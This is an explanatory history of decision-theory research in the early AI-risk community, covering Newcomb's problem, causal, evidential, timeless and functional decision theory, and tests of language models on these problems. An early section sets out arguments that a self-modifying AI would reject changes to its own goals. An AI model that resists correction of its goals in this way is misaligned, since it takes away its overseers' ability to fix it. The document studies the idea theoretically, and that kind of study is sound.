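# Origins of Decision Theory and Reflective Stability Research in the Early AI Risk Community

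## Self-modifying AI and the decision theories of 2008

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among actions whose outcomes are uncertain. Philosophers and economists developed it mostly with humans in mind. Between 2008 and 2014, a small group of researchers and hobbyists studied how an artificial intelligence should make decisions if it could rewrite its own program, and how it could trust the new version of itself that it wrote. Most of them worked for, or argued online with, the Singularity Institute, a non-profit in San Francisco that changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

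The central figure was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute and a research fellow there. In 2008 he was writing on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, where the two debated how suddenly a self-improving AI might gain power. Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* records that in February 2009 Yudkowsky used his posts from that blog to start LessWrong, the forum where most of the later discussion took place. Some of the ideas had appeared earlier on the everything-list, a mailing list for speculation about the theory that all possible universes exist. The cryptographer Wei Dai posted forerunners of his own decision theory there in 1999 and 2006, and Hal Finney, another cryptographer, came close to parts of Yudkowsky's in 2002. Gary Drescher, a computer scientist, published a book on related questions, *Good and Real*, in 2006. Vladimir Nesov and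 Vladimir Slepnev joined the discussion on LessWrong. Little of this work was published in journals, so an idea often circulated in emails and blog comments for a year or more before anyone wrote it up.

### Why a self-improving program would guard its goal

The institute's concern went back to the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be clever enough to improve themselves, and would keep doing so until they far surpassed human intelligence. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote that the institute aimed to reduce the risk of catastrophe from such an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky had been writing about self-rewriting programs for years. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he counted recursive self-improvement among the chief advantages an AI could have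 over evolved minds, and in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* he described how to design an AI with benevolent goals. "Friendly AI" became the community's name for a powerful AI that reliably acts well towards humans.

The designers of a self-modifying AI write only its first version, so the goal they give it has to survive every edit the program later makes to itself. In an essay drafted for the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2007) argued that being able to change one's motives is different from having a motive to change them. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die. An AI that judges its options by their effect on some goal would likewise normally reject a change to that goal, because a successor with a different goal would do less to achieve the current one.

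The computer scientist Steve Omohundro presented the argument to other AI researchers in a ten-minute talk in Memphis in March 2008. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), he observed that an edit to a system's own code affects its entire future, so a faster algorithm brings a lasting benefit and a mistake that alters the goal does lasting harm. Such a system would therefore study itself closely before changing anything, and would want its goal written down explicitly as a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. His example of a harmful change was an agent that loves books and, through a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion, ends up with the goal of burning them. He thought it hopeless to forbid self-modification, because a system barred from touching its own code could build a second agent to run the improved version, or put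 an interpreter on top of its old program and edit that.

Omohundro allowed for exceptions but dismissed a couple as unlikely, such as a utility function that rewards the agent for having a different utility function stored inside it. He took more interest in a case he credited to Carl Shulman. In a conflict, an agent may benefit from adding a desire for revenge to its own utility function, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and letting its opponent see the change, because the opponent then has reason not to attack. Here the agent has a motive to rewrite itself because another party can see what it is disposed to do. This turned out to be a much more general source of trouble than Omohundro could cover in a talk about drives.

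The argument gives a program a motive to keep its goal, but not the ability to do so. If each rewrite carried an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting the goal, the goal would survive a thousand rewrites only about 37 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky's answer in the 2007 essay was formal proof, which engineers already used to check chips with 155 million transistors, and which does not become less reliable as it gets longer. The proof he had in mind would show that the program tries to maximise a certain goal given its beliefs, and that it preserves this whole property, including the requirement to preserve it, whenever it modifies itself. It would cover only what happens inside the processor and would not guarantee a good outcome in the physical world.

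*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) had already described a computer program that rewrites itself once it has proved the rewrite is better. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine alongside a routine that searches for proofs. The starting software also contains axioms describing the hardware, the costs and rewards, whatever is known about the environment, and the starting software itself. The proof searcher works through pairs of candidate programs and candidate proofs until it proves that switching to a new program now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. The machine then switches. The new program may replace anything, including the proof searcher.

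Schmidhuber proved that this procedure accepts a rewrite only if it is better than keeping the current code, which includes the option of finding a better rewrite later. The procedure therefore doesn't simply take the first small improvement it finds. The guarantee is relative to the axioms, and the machine must ignore any improvement, however large, whose value it cannot prove with its available axioms, time and memory. MIRI researchers later criticised its rule for accepting changes. The machine also uses whatever definition of expected success its makers supply, and in 2008 decision theorists did not agree on that definition.

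In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) listed what a Friendly AI requires, starting with a way for a self-modifying goal system to keep an "abstract invariant", a property that every rewrite leaves unchanged. At the time he called this "relatively straightforward" in theory and worried instead about which invariant to choose. His profile on the website Edge, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*, gives the problem much more weight, using a "reflective decision theory" as its example of the obstacles to Friendly AI. Such a theory would be a foundation for describing agents that keep stable preferences while rewriting their source code. The goal-preservation argument does not supply that foundation, because it covers what the agent pursues but not whether the agent would keep its rule for choosing actions.

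### Expected utility, and two ways to compute it

The standard rule is to maximise expected utility. For each action, multiply the utility of every possible outcome by the outcome's probability given the action, and add up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action, *o* ranges over the outcomes, P is probability and U is the utility function. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) discusses an example from the economist Maurice Allais. Gamble A pays $2,500 with probability 33/34 and otherwise nothing, while gamble B pays $2,400 for certain. A rational person could prefer either gamble, depending on how they value money. If every dollar is worth the same to them, A is better, with an expected utility of about 2,426 against 2,400 for B. If they value each extra dollar less than the one before, with utility equal to the square root of the money, B is better, with an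 expected utility of about 49.0 against 48.5 for A.

Expected utility theory rules out switching preference between gambles A and B when the chance of playing either is reduced equally. If each gamble has only a 34 per cent chance of being played, both expected utilities shrink by the same factor, so their order cannot change. Yet many people who prefer B to A in the original gambles prefer A to B in the scaled-down versions. Suppose a switch selects the gamble and starts at B. Someone with those preferences will pay a penny to set it to A before the die roll that decides whether the game goes ahead. If it does, they will pay another penny to set it back to B, leaving them with the gamble they started with and two cents poorer. This fault is called dynamic inconsistency, in which a person's earlier and later selves want different things done even though what they value has not changed.

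In the formula, P(o | a) could mean either the probability of the outcome on learning that one does *a* or the probability that doing *a* would cause the outcome.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) takes the first reading. An EDT agent uses ordinary conditional probability to choose the act that would be the best news. Causal decision theory (CDT) takes the second. A CDT agent holds fixed everything its act cannot influence and chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The two readings nearly always agree in daily life, since acts are usually good news because of what they cause.

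Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) lead to different choices when a third factor causes both the act and the outcome. Yudkowsky imagines a gene that makes people likely to chew gum and also likely to die of throat abscesses. Ninety per cent of chewers die of abscesses before the age of 50, compared with ten per cent of everyone else. Chewing nevertheless protects the throat. It lowers the death rate from 99 to 89 per cent among people with the gene, and from 11 to 8 per cent among people without it. A CDT agent therefore chews. A simple EDT agent abstains because chewing is evidence of having the gene, even though abstaining does not change whether the agent has it. Some defenders of EDT reply that an agent who has noticed its own urge to chew already has this evidence, so the act adds nothing to it.

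### Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy

The two theories differ most sharply on a problem that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, while box B is opaque. The chooser may take only box B or both boxes. A being with an excellent record of predicting such choices has already put $1,000,000 in box B if it predicted that the chooser would take only B, and has left B empty if it predicted that the chooser would take both. Nothing can now change the contents.

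Say the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, whichever choice people make. An EDT agent calculates that taking B alone is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 on average, and taking both is worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000, so it takes only B. A CDT agent starts from some probability *p* that B is already full, which its choice cannot change. Taking B alone is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more. The CDT agent therefore takes both whatever *p* is, and usually leaves with $1,000.

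In 2008, CDT was the dominant view among decision theorists, but opinion outside the field was less settled. *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2009), co-written by Benford, who had worked with Newcomb, reports that Newcomb would have taken only box B. It also quotes Nozick's remark that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people divide about evenly on what it is. Yudkowsky also favored taking only box B, because he thought rational agents should end up with the money.

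The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma raises the same question as Newcomb's problem without a mind-reading being, which may seem remote from engineering. Two players who cannot communicate each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. Each receives $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting earns a player a dollar more whatever the other does, so two CDT agents both defect and get $1 each, when they could have had $2 each by cooperating.

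Suppose the other player is an exact copy of the agent. Humans can't be copied this way, but programs are easy to duplicate, and two runs of one deterministic program on the same input give the same output. The CDT agent still defects, because its move does not cause the copy's. The EDT agent treats its own move as evidence about the copy's. If the two moves match with probability *q*, cooperating is worth 2*q* dollars and defecting 3 − 2*q*, so the EDT agent cooperates whenever *q* is above three quarters. Against an exact copy, *q* is 1, so it cooperates. Against a stranger, its move is only weak evidence about the other player's, so it defects, as the CDT agent does. The copy has the same role here as Newcomb's predictor, and Yudkowsky noted in 2008 that the Prisoner's Dilemma was generally held to be a special case of Newcomb's problem.

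### Reflective consistency and reflective stability

Philosophers argued mostly about what to do once the boxes are on the table, but a program that can edit itself can also decide beforehand how it will choose. Suppose a CDT agent learns today that the predictor will examine it tomorrow. If it leaves its code alone, the predictor will foresee two-boxing and leave B empty, and the agent will get $1,000. It can instead edit its code so that it still chooses by causal consequences except in Newcomb's problem, where it takes only box B. That edit happens before the prediction and causes the predictor to fill the box, so by the agent's own causal standard it is worth $999,000.

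An agent has *reflective consistency* if it would keep its decision procedure when free to rewrite it. A CDT agent that expects to meet Newcomb's problem lacks this property, though one that first hears of the problem after the boxes are sealed sees nothing to gain from a rewrite. Defenders of CDT can reply that this is not dynamic inconsistency of the Allais kind, because the agent's preferences never reverse; an early commitment has an effect that a late choice lacks. Yudkowsky accepted that they could dispute the label, but held that the agent plainly wishes for a different procedure. The philosopher Schwarz likewise calls it uncontroversial that anyone able to commit to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. He adds that the later self then merely executes the plan, so the commitment leaves open which choice is rational for someone who still has one.

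EDT fares no better, and Yudkowsky devised a counterpart to Newcomb's problem to show this. Subjects in a trial drink one of two sodas, assigned at random. One gives them an unconscious craving for chocolate ice cream, the other for vanilla. Those who drank the chocolate soda later receive $1,000,000, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. In past trials, 90 per cent of those who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda. When offered the ice cream, an EDT agent eats chocolate, because it expects $900,000 if it chooses chocolate and $101,000 if it chooses vanilla. Before the soda arrives, it would commit to vanilla, because a commitment made then is no evidence about the soda, and it expects $501,000 from vanilla and $500,000 from chocolate. The agent receives the same payment for eating vanilla whenever it makes the decision, yet it would pay to prevent its later self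 from choosing.

These demonstrations cover particular problems. Yudkowsky conceded that he knew of no general formal way to compute the expected utility of one decision procedure against another. Failing the test is not always a fault, since a being that punishes one way of thinking can give any agent that thinks that way a reason to change. An agent can also pass trivially, by valuing its own way of reasoning above anything it might gain by changing.

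*Reflective stability* is a stronger condition than reflective consistency. It requires an agent's goals and decision rule to persist through repeated self-modification, or through a line of successors, each built by its predecessor. The Alignment Forum entry *reflective stability* illustrates the difference with a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches some threshold. If the threshold is 10, the agent would accept a new satisficer that delivers 10, so it is willing to remain as it is and is reflectively consistent. But it would also accept a maximiser that delivers 50. Its rule does not favour satisficers, so a single rewrite may turn it into a maximiser. By contrast, an agent that wants only as many paperclips as possible is reflectively stable in its goal, because it builds only successors that share that goal.

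Stability was the property that mattered to anyone hoping to prove something about the thousandth version of a self-modifying program, but neither of the standard decision theories was even consistent. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, posted on 31 January 2008, Yudkowsky argued that an AI built to take both boxes would rewrite itself to take one if it considered in advance that it might face the choice. Adding an exception for Newcomb's problem would not help the AI when it faced a copy of itself, or a similar problem that nobody had thought of yet, so it would have to become the kind of agent that generally does well on such problems. He asked whether anyone could specify that kind of agent formally. He said that he could, but that he had shelved the write-up when it began to turn into a small book.

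## "Rational agents should win": the Newcomb argument

In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky explained why he wanted a decision theory of his own but did not present it. In his version of the puzzle, the predictor is Omega, a superintelligence from another galaxy that has predicted correctly in all 100 games it has played. Defenders of CDT held that Omega simply favours the irrational. Yudkowsky thought they were working in the wrong order. He proposed to look first at which agents leave with the most money, then work out what kind of agent does so, and only then decide what counts as "reasonable". His slogan was that rational agents should win, where winning means getting more of whatever the agent values, which can include other people's happiness.

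### Envying someone else's choice

The slogan needs a limit, since some prizes have nothing to do with rationality. Omega might pay everyone who carries a certain gene. Or it might pay people who choose the option that comes last alphabetically in English, but only if they choose it for that reason. Yudkowsky set such prizes aside. Newcomb's problem is different because Omega fills box B for anyone it expects to take only B, however they arrive at that choice.

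His opponent in the essay is Rachel, a character from James Joyce's *Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*. Rachel takes the extra $1,000 and gets nothing else, while Irene refuses it and gets the million. When Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were more like her, Rachel admits that she does, but says she is wishing for Irene's options. She argues that the million was available to Irene but never to her, so taking the thousand was the best she could do.

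Yudkowsky replied that only their choices separate the two women. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Omega's payment depends on what a player chooses and on nothing else about the player.
2. So a two-boxer could have had the million by choosing differently.
3. It makes sense to envy someone's genes or luck, but nobody can claim to be more rational than another person while envying that person's choice and nothing more.
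4. CDT predictably leaves its followers in this position, so the fault lies with CDT.

Rachel would reject the second step. Box B was already empty, so taking it alone would have left her with nothing. The step works only if the prediction would also have been different had she chosen differently, and the essay contains no theory of why it would. Yudkowsky answered that a player can just take B without believing that the choice affects the box. He also gave a version with higher stakes, in which the player's daughter has a disease that kills 90 per cent of patients, box A holds a serum with a 20 per cent chance of curing her, and box B may hold one with a 95 per cent chance. He expected a parent in that position to wish that taking only B were reasonable, and thought the wish was a reason to revise one's idea of reasonableness. He conceded that none of this was a conclusive criticism of CDT.

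### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The exchange was already old. David Lewis took the title of *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) from a question one-boxers used to taunt two-boxers. Lewis, a two-boxer, answered that there was no million for two-boxers to take when they chose, because the predictor had reserved the riches for the irrational. Allan Gibbard and William Harper had made the same point in 1978, arguing that irrational people will get rich if a good predictor rewards irrationality, but that this is no argument for being irrational.

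Lewis then asked whether a one-boxer has to accept that moral, and regretfully concluded that the answer was no. He imagined a predictor who instead leaves a million only for players he expects to make the choice that is irrational by EDT's standard. If he announces this and the players believe him, making that choice is strong evidence of being a millionaire. EDT therefore recommends it, which means it is not irrational by EDT's standard, and the story is contradictory. A follower of CDT can expect, at the moment of choosing, that the irrational choice will be the lucrative one, but a follower of EDT never can. Lewis called the result a standoff, since each side can consistently keep its view. The two-boxer's reply is coherent, but it will not persuade anyone who doubts that two-boxing was rational in the first place.

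### How good the predictor has to be

The predictor can be far worse than Omega. Let *r* be the probability that it predicts correctly, whichever choice the player makes. The expected payments, conditional on each choice, are:

B alone: *r* × $1,000,000

Both boxes: (1 − *r*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking only box B has the higher expected payout when 2,000,000*r* is more than 1,001,000, or when *r* exceeds 50.05 per cent. The predictor therefore needs to be only slightly better than chance, which weakens the objection that the puzzle is science fiction. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) presents concrete scenarios to show that the problem could arise in real life. However, the predictor has to be this accurate given everything the player already knows. If it relies only on the fact that philosophers tend to take both boxes, a player who knows she is a philosopher learns nothing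 more about box B from her own choice.

The threshold is low because the million is so much larger than the thousand. In a comment quoted in *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal test of language models, Brian Tomasik suggested replacing the million with $1,001. The predictor must then be right more than 99.95 per cent of the time for taking only box B to have the higher expected payoff. He argued that someone unsure which decision theory is correct has good reason to one-box in the original problem, where a wrong two-boxer misses out on $999,000 and a wrong one-boxer on only $1,000. The size of the prize may explain some of the intuitive appeal of one-boxing.

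None of this arithmetic troubles a two-boxer, who thinks it makes the wrong comparison. Suppose 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers face a predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time:

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Box B full | 900 people get $1,000,000 | 100 people get $1,001,000 |
| Box B empty | 100 people get nothing | 900 people get $1,000 |
| Average | $900,000 | $101,000 |

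One-boxers do much better on average, but two-boxers get $1,000 more in either of the upper rows. *Riches and Rationality*, a paper in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, presents both arguments through two characters. Erica took one box because the expected value was much higher, and Chloe tells her that she would have been $1,000 richer with both, whatever the prediction was.

Chloe's principle is that nobody should choose an act they know will leave them worse off than some identifiable alternative. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, a post on a book by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, Schwarz reports Ahmed's reply that whatever supports this principle for single acts supports it equally for sequences of acts. Ahmed constructed puzzles in which a CDT agent appears to violate the principle over a sequence of acts. Defenders of CDT therefore may not always be able to rely on the comparison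 along the rows.

### What a CDT agent would turn itself into

Yudkowsky also argues that a CDT agent expecting Newcomb's problem would rewrite itself to take one box. This argument does not depend on which comparison is right. The rewrite would be narrow, however, because it can influence only predictions based on the agent's state afterwards.

Suppose the agent rewrites itself at seven. One predictor copied its code at six, another will copy it at eight, and both will offer it boxes at noon. The rewrite can cause the eight o'clock predictor to fill its box B, but it can't change what the six o'clock predictor copied. The agent therefore writes a successor that takes one box from the later predictor and both boxes from the earlier one. If the earlier predictor foresaw this from the code it copied, the successor finds that predictor's box B empty. Similarly, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the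 successor will cooperate with copies of the agent made after seven and defect against a copy made at six. This is not the generally successful agent that Yudkowsky wanted, because its behaviour depends on whether a copy was made before or after the rewrite, which may make no difference to how accurately anyone can predict it.

CDT is therefore reflectively inconsistent, because at noon it recommends taking both boxes from both predictors, but at seven it recommends building an agent that will do otherwise.

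A defender of CDT can accept all of this, because a disposition can be worth having even if it leads to irrational acts. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a post on LessWrong, gives the example of someone who earns a reward whenever they honestly believe the conclusion of a fallacious argument. They would benefit from becoming gullible, but the arguments would still be fallacious. This is a respectable position about rationality, but it doesn't help an engineer who has proved something about a CDT program, because the program will soon be running a different decision rule.

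### Which problems are fair

If winning is the test, somebody has to say which contests count. Two standard puzzles show how hard that is.

The first comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a man dying in the desert with no money on him. The driver is good at reading people, and will take him to town only if he predicts that the man will pay him $1,000 on arrival, though nothing can force the man to pay once he is there. A CDT agent would refuse, since paying would only cost him money. An EDT agent would also refuse, because in town he already knows that he is alive, so paying would give him no further good news. If the driver predicts this, he leaves either agent behind. If survival is worth $1,000,000 to the man and the driver is right with probability *r*, being the kind of person who pays is worth *r* × $999,000 and being the kind who refuses is worth (1 − *r*) × $1,000,000.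 Payers do better once *r* passes about 50.03 per cent. EDT therefore loses in Parfit's hitchhiker, although it wins in Newcomb's problem when the agent cannot see inside box B.

The smoking lesion has the same structure as Yudkowsky's chewing-gum case. A genetic lesion tends to cause both smoking and lung cancer, but smoking itself is harmless and enjoyable, so a CDT agent smokes and a simple EDT agent abstains. Applying the slogan about winning crudely leads to a bad choice here. In the gum version, 90 per cent of abstainers survive and only 10 per cent of chewers do, so anyone who copies the survivors will stop chewing and gain nothing by it. Yudkowsky could reply that the abstainers mostly owe their survival to their genes, which he allowed people to envy. But that reply requires judging which correlations run through the choice itself, which cannot be done by counting winners. Defenders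 of EDT can again appeal to the agent's awareness of its own urge (the tickle defence). Emery Cooper, who works on decision theory and language models, notes that an EDT agent who reasons this way smokes too.

### Schwarz's referee report

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI later tried to define a fair problem in a paper on functional decision theory (FDT), which descends from the theories in the next two sections. An FDT agent considers what would follow from each possible output of its decision procedure, everywhere that output makes a difference, including inside a predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares called a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its actual and counterfactual behaviour in that problem. They held that an FDT agent does at least as well as CDT and EDT agents in all fair problems. Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and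 recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it. He published his criticisms in 2018 as *On Functional Decision Theory*.

Schwarz thought the definition of fairness assumed what it needed to prove. A causal decision theorist will say Newcomb's problem is unfair because the outcome depends partly on the box's contents, which the player cannot control. If "depends" means evidential dependence instead, EDT will often do better than FDT. Schwarz could find no neutral reading of the definition on which FDT always did best.

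Schwarz also questioned how Yudkowsky and Soares measured a decision theory's success. Suppose someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, and will never face anything similar again. The blackmailer predicts people very reliably but not perfectly. An FDT agent refuses to pay, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz called this advice insane, since the blackmail has already happened. He granted that neither side could prove its judgement from neutral premises, and that purely selfish FDT agents might well do better over a lifetime. In his view, doing better over a lifetime shows only which rule an engineer should install in an agent, and only for some environments, since someone might offer FDT agents bad options and CDT agents good ones.

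His own counterexample concerns a man deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. The man would rather exist miserably than not exist, and he believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist. So he follows FDT by having children and is miserable, while a CDT agent in his position stays childless and is happier.

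Schwarz would rather build a CDT agent with different values. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of the previous section, the players' combined winnings are $4 if both cooperate, $3 if one does and $2 if neither does. An agent who values the copy's money as much as its own will therefore cooperate whatever the copy does, and it needs no new decision theory to do so. This approach suits evolution, or an engineer free to choose what a machine cares about, but it is less useful to someone who wants a program to pursue a goal that is already fixed.

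His most technical complaint was that FDT agents have to reason from mathematical falsehoods. A decision procedure is a fixed function, so if it outputs "two boxes", supposing that it outputs "one box" is like supposing that there is a largest prime. In ordinary logic, anything follows from such a supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that they had no account of how to do this reasoning.

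The replies came mostly from readers online. A commenter, artifax, argued that most situations in which FDT agents lose cannot occur if the predictor is perfect, and are rarer than those in which they win if it is imperfect. Schwarz answered that he had meant imperfect predictors. He accepted the point about averages, but thought it fairer to compare the theories across many decision problems regardless of how often each arises. On LessWrong, the user dxu objected that a person facing blackmail cannot assume they are the real victim, since they may be the hypothetical version whose response the blackmailer is predicting. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could change it. The remaining disagreement was over whether the history of a situation bears on what to do in it, and neither side had an argument that the other had to accept.

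### A theory of commitment

CDT and EDT concern which act is rational now, while FDT and its predecessors may concern which commitments an agent should make in advance. Both sides already agree that an agent benefits from committing to refuse blackmail. An agent could commit today to always doing whatever it would have been best to have committed to. It would then act much as an FDT agent does, without having to claim that its choice changes the past or that each act is rational on its own.

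This makes the behaviour easier to understand, but some of it is still hard to accept. In a case devised by the philosopher Will MacAskill, a player must take one of two boxes. One visibly contains a live bomb, and the other carries a small, certain cost. The predictor, which errs once in a trillion trillion times, put the bomb in the first box because it expected the player to avoid it. A player who had made the general commitment, and had accepted a tiny risk of death to avoid the small cost, must now take the box with the bomb.

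The commitment reading also has the problem of the six o'clock predictor, because a causal reason for committing today applies only to predictions made from today onwards. People can mostly ignore this, since nobody has predicted their earlier selves in enough detail for it to matter, but a program with old copies of itself in storage cannot.

### What language models choose

Researchers have since tested AI systems on these problems, usually with DTBench, which the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues at the research organisation Redwood Research created. According to Epoch AI, it has 407 questions with correct answers, such as what CDT recommends in a given case, and 130 about the model's own attitudes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that models which reason more accurately about decision theory also agree more with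 EDT, though on closer inspection the preference looked more like one for FDT. In 102 transcripts, Mythos 5 explicitly worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them it concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always chose their shared answer. In the other 12 it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT rather than EDT, and it chose FDT's answer in 10.

This is weak evidence that Yudkowsky was right, because the models may have learned the view from people who hold it. One-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing in a 2013 survey of more than 1,000 LessWrong users, but two-boxing was the most common answer in a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, at about 39 per cent.

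Training can also push a model the other way, toward causal decision theory. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, researchers trained the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 on 32 versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 points and the cooperator lost 1. At each training step, the model answered each prompt 16 times. The researchers scored each answer by its average result against the other 15, then reinforced answers that beat the group's average and discouraged those below it.

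If 12 of the 16 answers cooperate, they average about 0.47 points each, while the four that defect average 1.6. The training therefore favours defection, although 16 cooperators would average 1 point and 16 defectors would get nothing. After 70 steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct theory when asked directly. On the 130 attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the EDT side to the CDT side and two moved the other way. The researchers had simplified the set-up so that they could observe the effect with few resources, and had no good estimate of how large it would be when commercial models are trained.

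## Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky shelved timeless decision theory (TDT) in 2008, then released it in pieces over the next two years. Under TDT, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the computation it is running, everywhere that computation runs. He had already introduced part of the idea, without the name, in his essays on free will. He argued there that upbringing and education determine which person makes a decision, but that the decision is still up to that person.

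In July 2009, someone at the Singularity Institute's summer project asked whether any part of the Friendly AI problem was separate enough for someone else to work on. Yudkowsky responded with a post about decision problems that timeless decision theory (TDT) could not handle. He said that the theory itself would take a long series of posts to explain and that he had more urgent things to write. Wei Dai thought it unlikely to appear soon, and on 13 August he published his own theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Six days later Yudkowsky posted *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a list of starting ideas from which a well-prepared reader could rebuild the theory. In a long manuscript in 2010, he diagrammed the classic problems and described the procedure in words, but he postponed the formal algorithm and the manuscript ends without it.

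### The calculators on Mars and Venus

TDT's mathematics comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who represented cause and effect as a graph. Each node is a fact about the world, and an arrow runs from each cause to its effects. A node's value depends on the nodes that point to it and on its own chance factor, which is independent of every other node's. If neither of two events causes the other, someone who knows all their common causes and has seen none of their common effects can learn nothing more about one event by observing the other.

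Pearl's rule holds for two copies of a letter sealed in envelopes and sent to Mars and Venus. Someone who has not read the letter can open the Mars envelope and learn what the Venus envelope contains, while someone who read it before it left Earth learns nothing new. Yudkowsky found that the rule fails for two calculators sent to the same planets, both set to multiply 123 by 456. An engineer can inspect every part of both machines before launch and still not know what they will display, because she has not done the multiplication. When she hears that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, she will conclude that the Venus one does too. Her inspection covered all the physical common causes, so the rule implies that the displays should be independent given what she knew. Yudkowsky concluded that the graph needs another node for the unknown result of 123 × 456, with an arrow to each calculator.

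The extra node behaves much like an ordinary cause. If three slightly unreliable calculators show 56,088, 56,088 and 56,086, most people will infer that the right answer is probably 56,088, just as they would estimate a room's temperature from three thermometers. The engineer's ignorance is an example of *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what follows from the facts one already knows.

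A program making a decision is in the engineer's position. It may have read its own source code and know that a predictor has a copy, without yet knowing what it will decide. It still expects the decision and the prediction to match. By the same reasoning, the graph needs a node for the output of the decision computation, with one arrow to the program's act and another to the prediction.

### The procedure

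A TDT agent goes through these steps:

1. Draw a causal graph of the situation, including any predictors, other players and payoffs.
2. Add a node for the unknown output of the computation that is now deciding, with an arrow to everything that output affects, such as the agent's own act, the acts of its copies and any prediction based on simulating it.
3. Condition on the computation's known starting state, which includes the agent's code, its goals and its observations.
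4. For each possible output, cut the arrows running into the output node, set the node to that output and recalculate everything downstream.
5. Give the output with the highest expected utility.

*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* compresses this into a formula, which in the notation of the first section is:

choice = argmax over *a* of Σ P(this computation outputs *a* □→ *o* | everything else) × U(*o*)

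The symbol □→ stands for "if this were so, that would be so", and "argmax" picks the action *a* that makes the sum largest. Followers of CDT also cut arrows and recalculate what lies downstream, but they make the cut at the agent's physical act.

The words "this computation" refer to the formula itself, so the agent has to reason about its own output in order to produce it. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, which Yudkowsky posted on 20 August 2009, shows how this could go wrong. Suppose an agent has seven actions, worth 1 to 7 points, and has already found that the seventh is worth 7. When it considers the sixth, it knows that it always picks the best action, so it infers that if it picked the sixth, the sixth would be worth at least 7. But the sixth is worth 6. A TDT agent avoids the contradiction because it has cut the arrows into its output, so when it supposes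 that it makes a choice, it cannot infer anything about its reasons for that choice.

### Newcomb's problem and the copy

In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the output node to both the agent's act and Omega's prediction, and another runs from the prediction to the contents of box B. Setting the output node to "B alone" therefore changes the prediction as well as the act. If Omega is right 90 per cent of the time, the agent calculates the same expected payments as an EDT agent and takes only box B.

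A CDT agent cuts the causal graph at its own act, so its choice does not change its estimate of what was predicted. If half of all players take one box, the agent may give box B an even chance of being full and expect $501,000 from taking both, but nine times in ten it will get $1,000. Yudkowsky considered this an error in the calculation itself, even in problems where CDT recommends the right act. The criticism does not apply to a CDT agent that knows it tends to take both boxes. Such an agent can set the probability at 10 per cent, correctly expect $101,000 and still take both.

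TDT recommends taking both boxes from some accurate predictors. The philosopher in the previous section should take both, because her predictor goes only by her profession. Her starting state already accounts for the match between her choice and the prediction, so the graph has no arrow from the output node to the prediction.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, the output node has an arrow to each player's move. Setting the node to "cooperate" makes both players cooperate and pays $2, while setting it to "defect" makes both defect and pays $1. The agent therefore cooperates, without the change in values that Schwarz would have made.

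Two separately written TDT programs are harder to handle. Each would defect against an opponent that cooperates regardless, because doing so pays $3. Each would cooperate only if the other's cooperation depended on its own, which leads to an endless series of conditions. Yudkowsky ended the series with an argument from symmetry. Both players face the same problem and reason in the same way, so each can expect the other to reach the same answer, and mutual cooperation beats mutual defection. A commenter objected that anyone allowed to argue from symmetry could solve the Prisoner's Dilemma without TDT. Yudkowsky answered that a CDT agent may well prove that the two moves will match but cannot use the proof, because it holds the other player's move fixed when it compares its own options.

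In Parfit's hitchhiker, a TDT agent that has reached town already knows that the driver rescued it. It still recalculates whether the rescue would have happened under each choice, because the driver acted on a prediction of whether it would pay. It concludes that if it refused to pay, the driver would have left it in the desert. It therefore pays, even if it never promised to and did not know at the time that the driver was reading its face.

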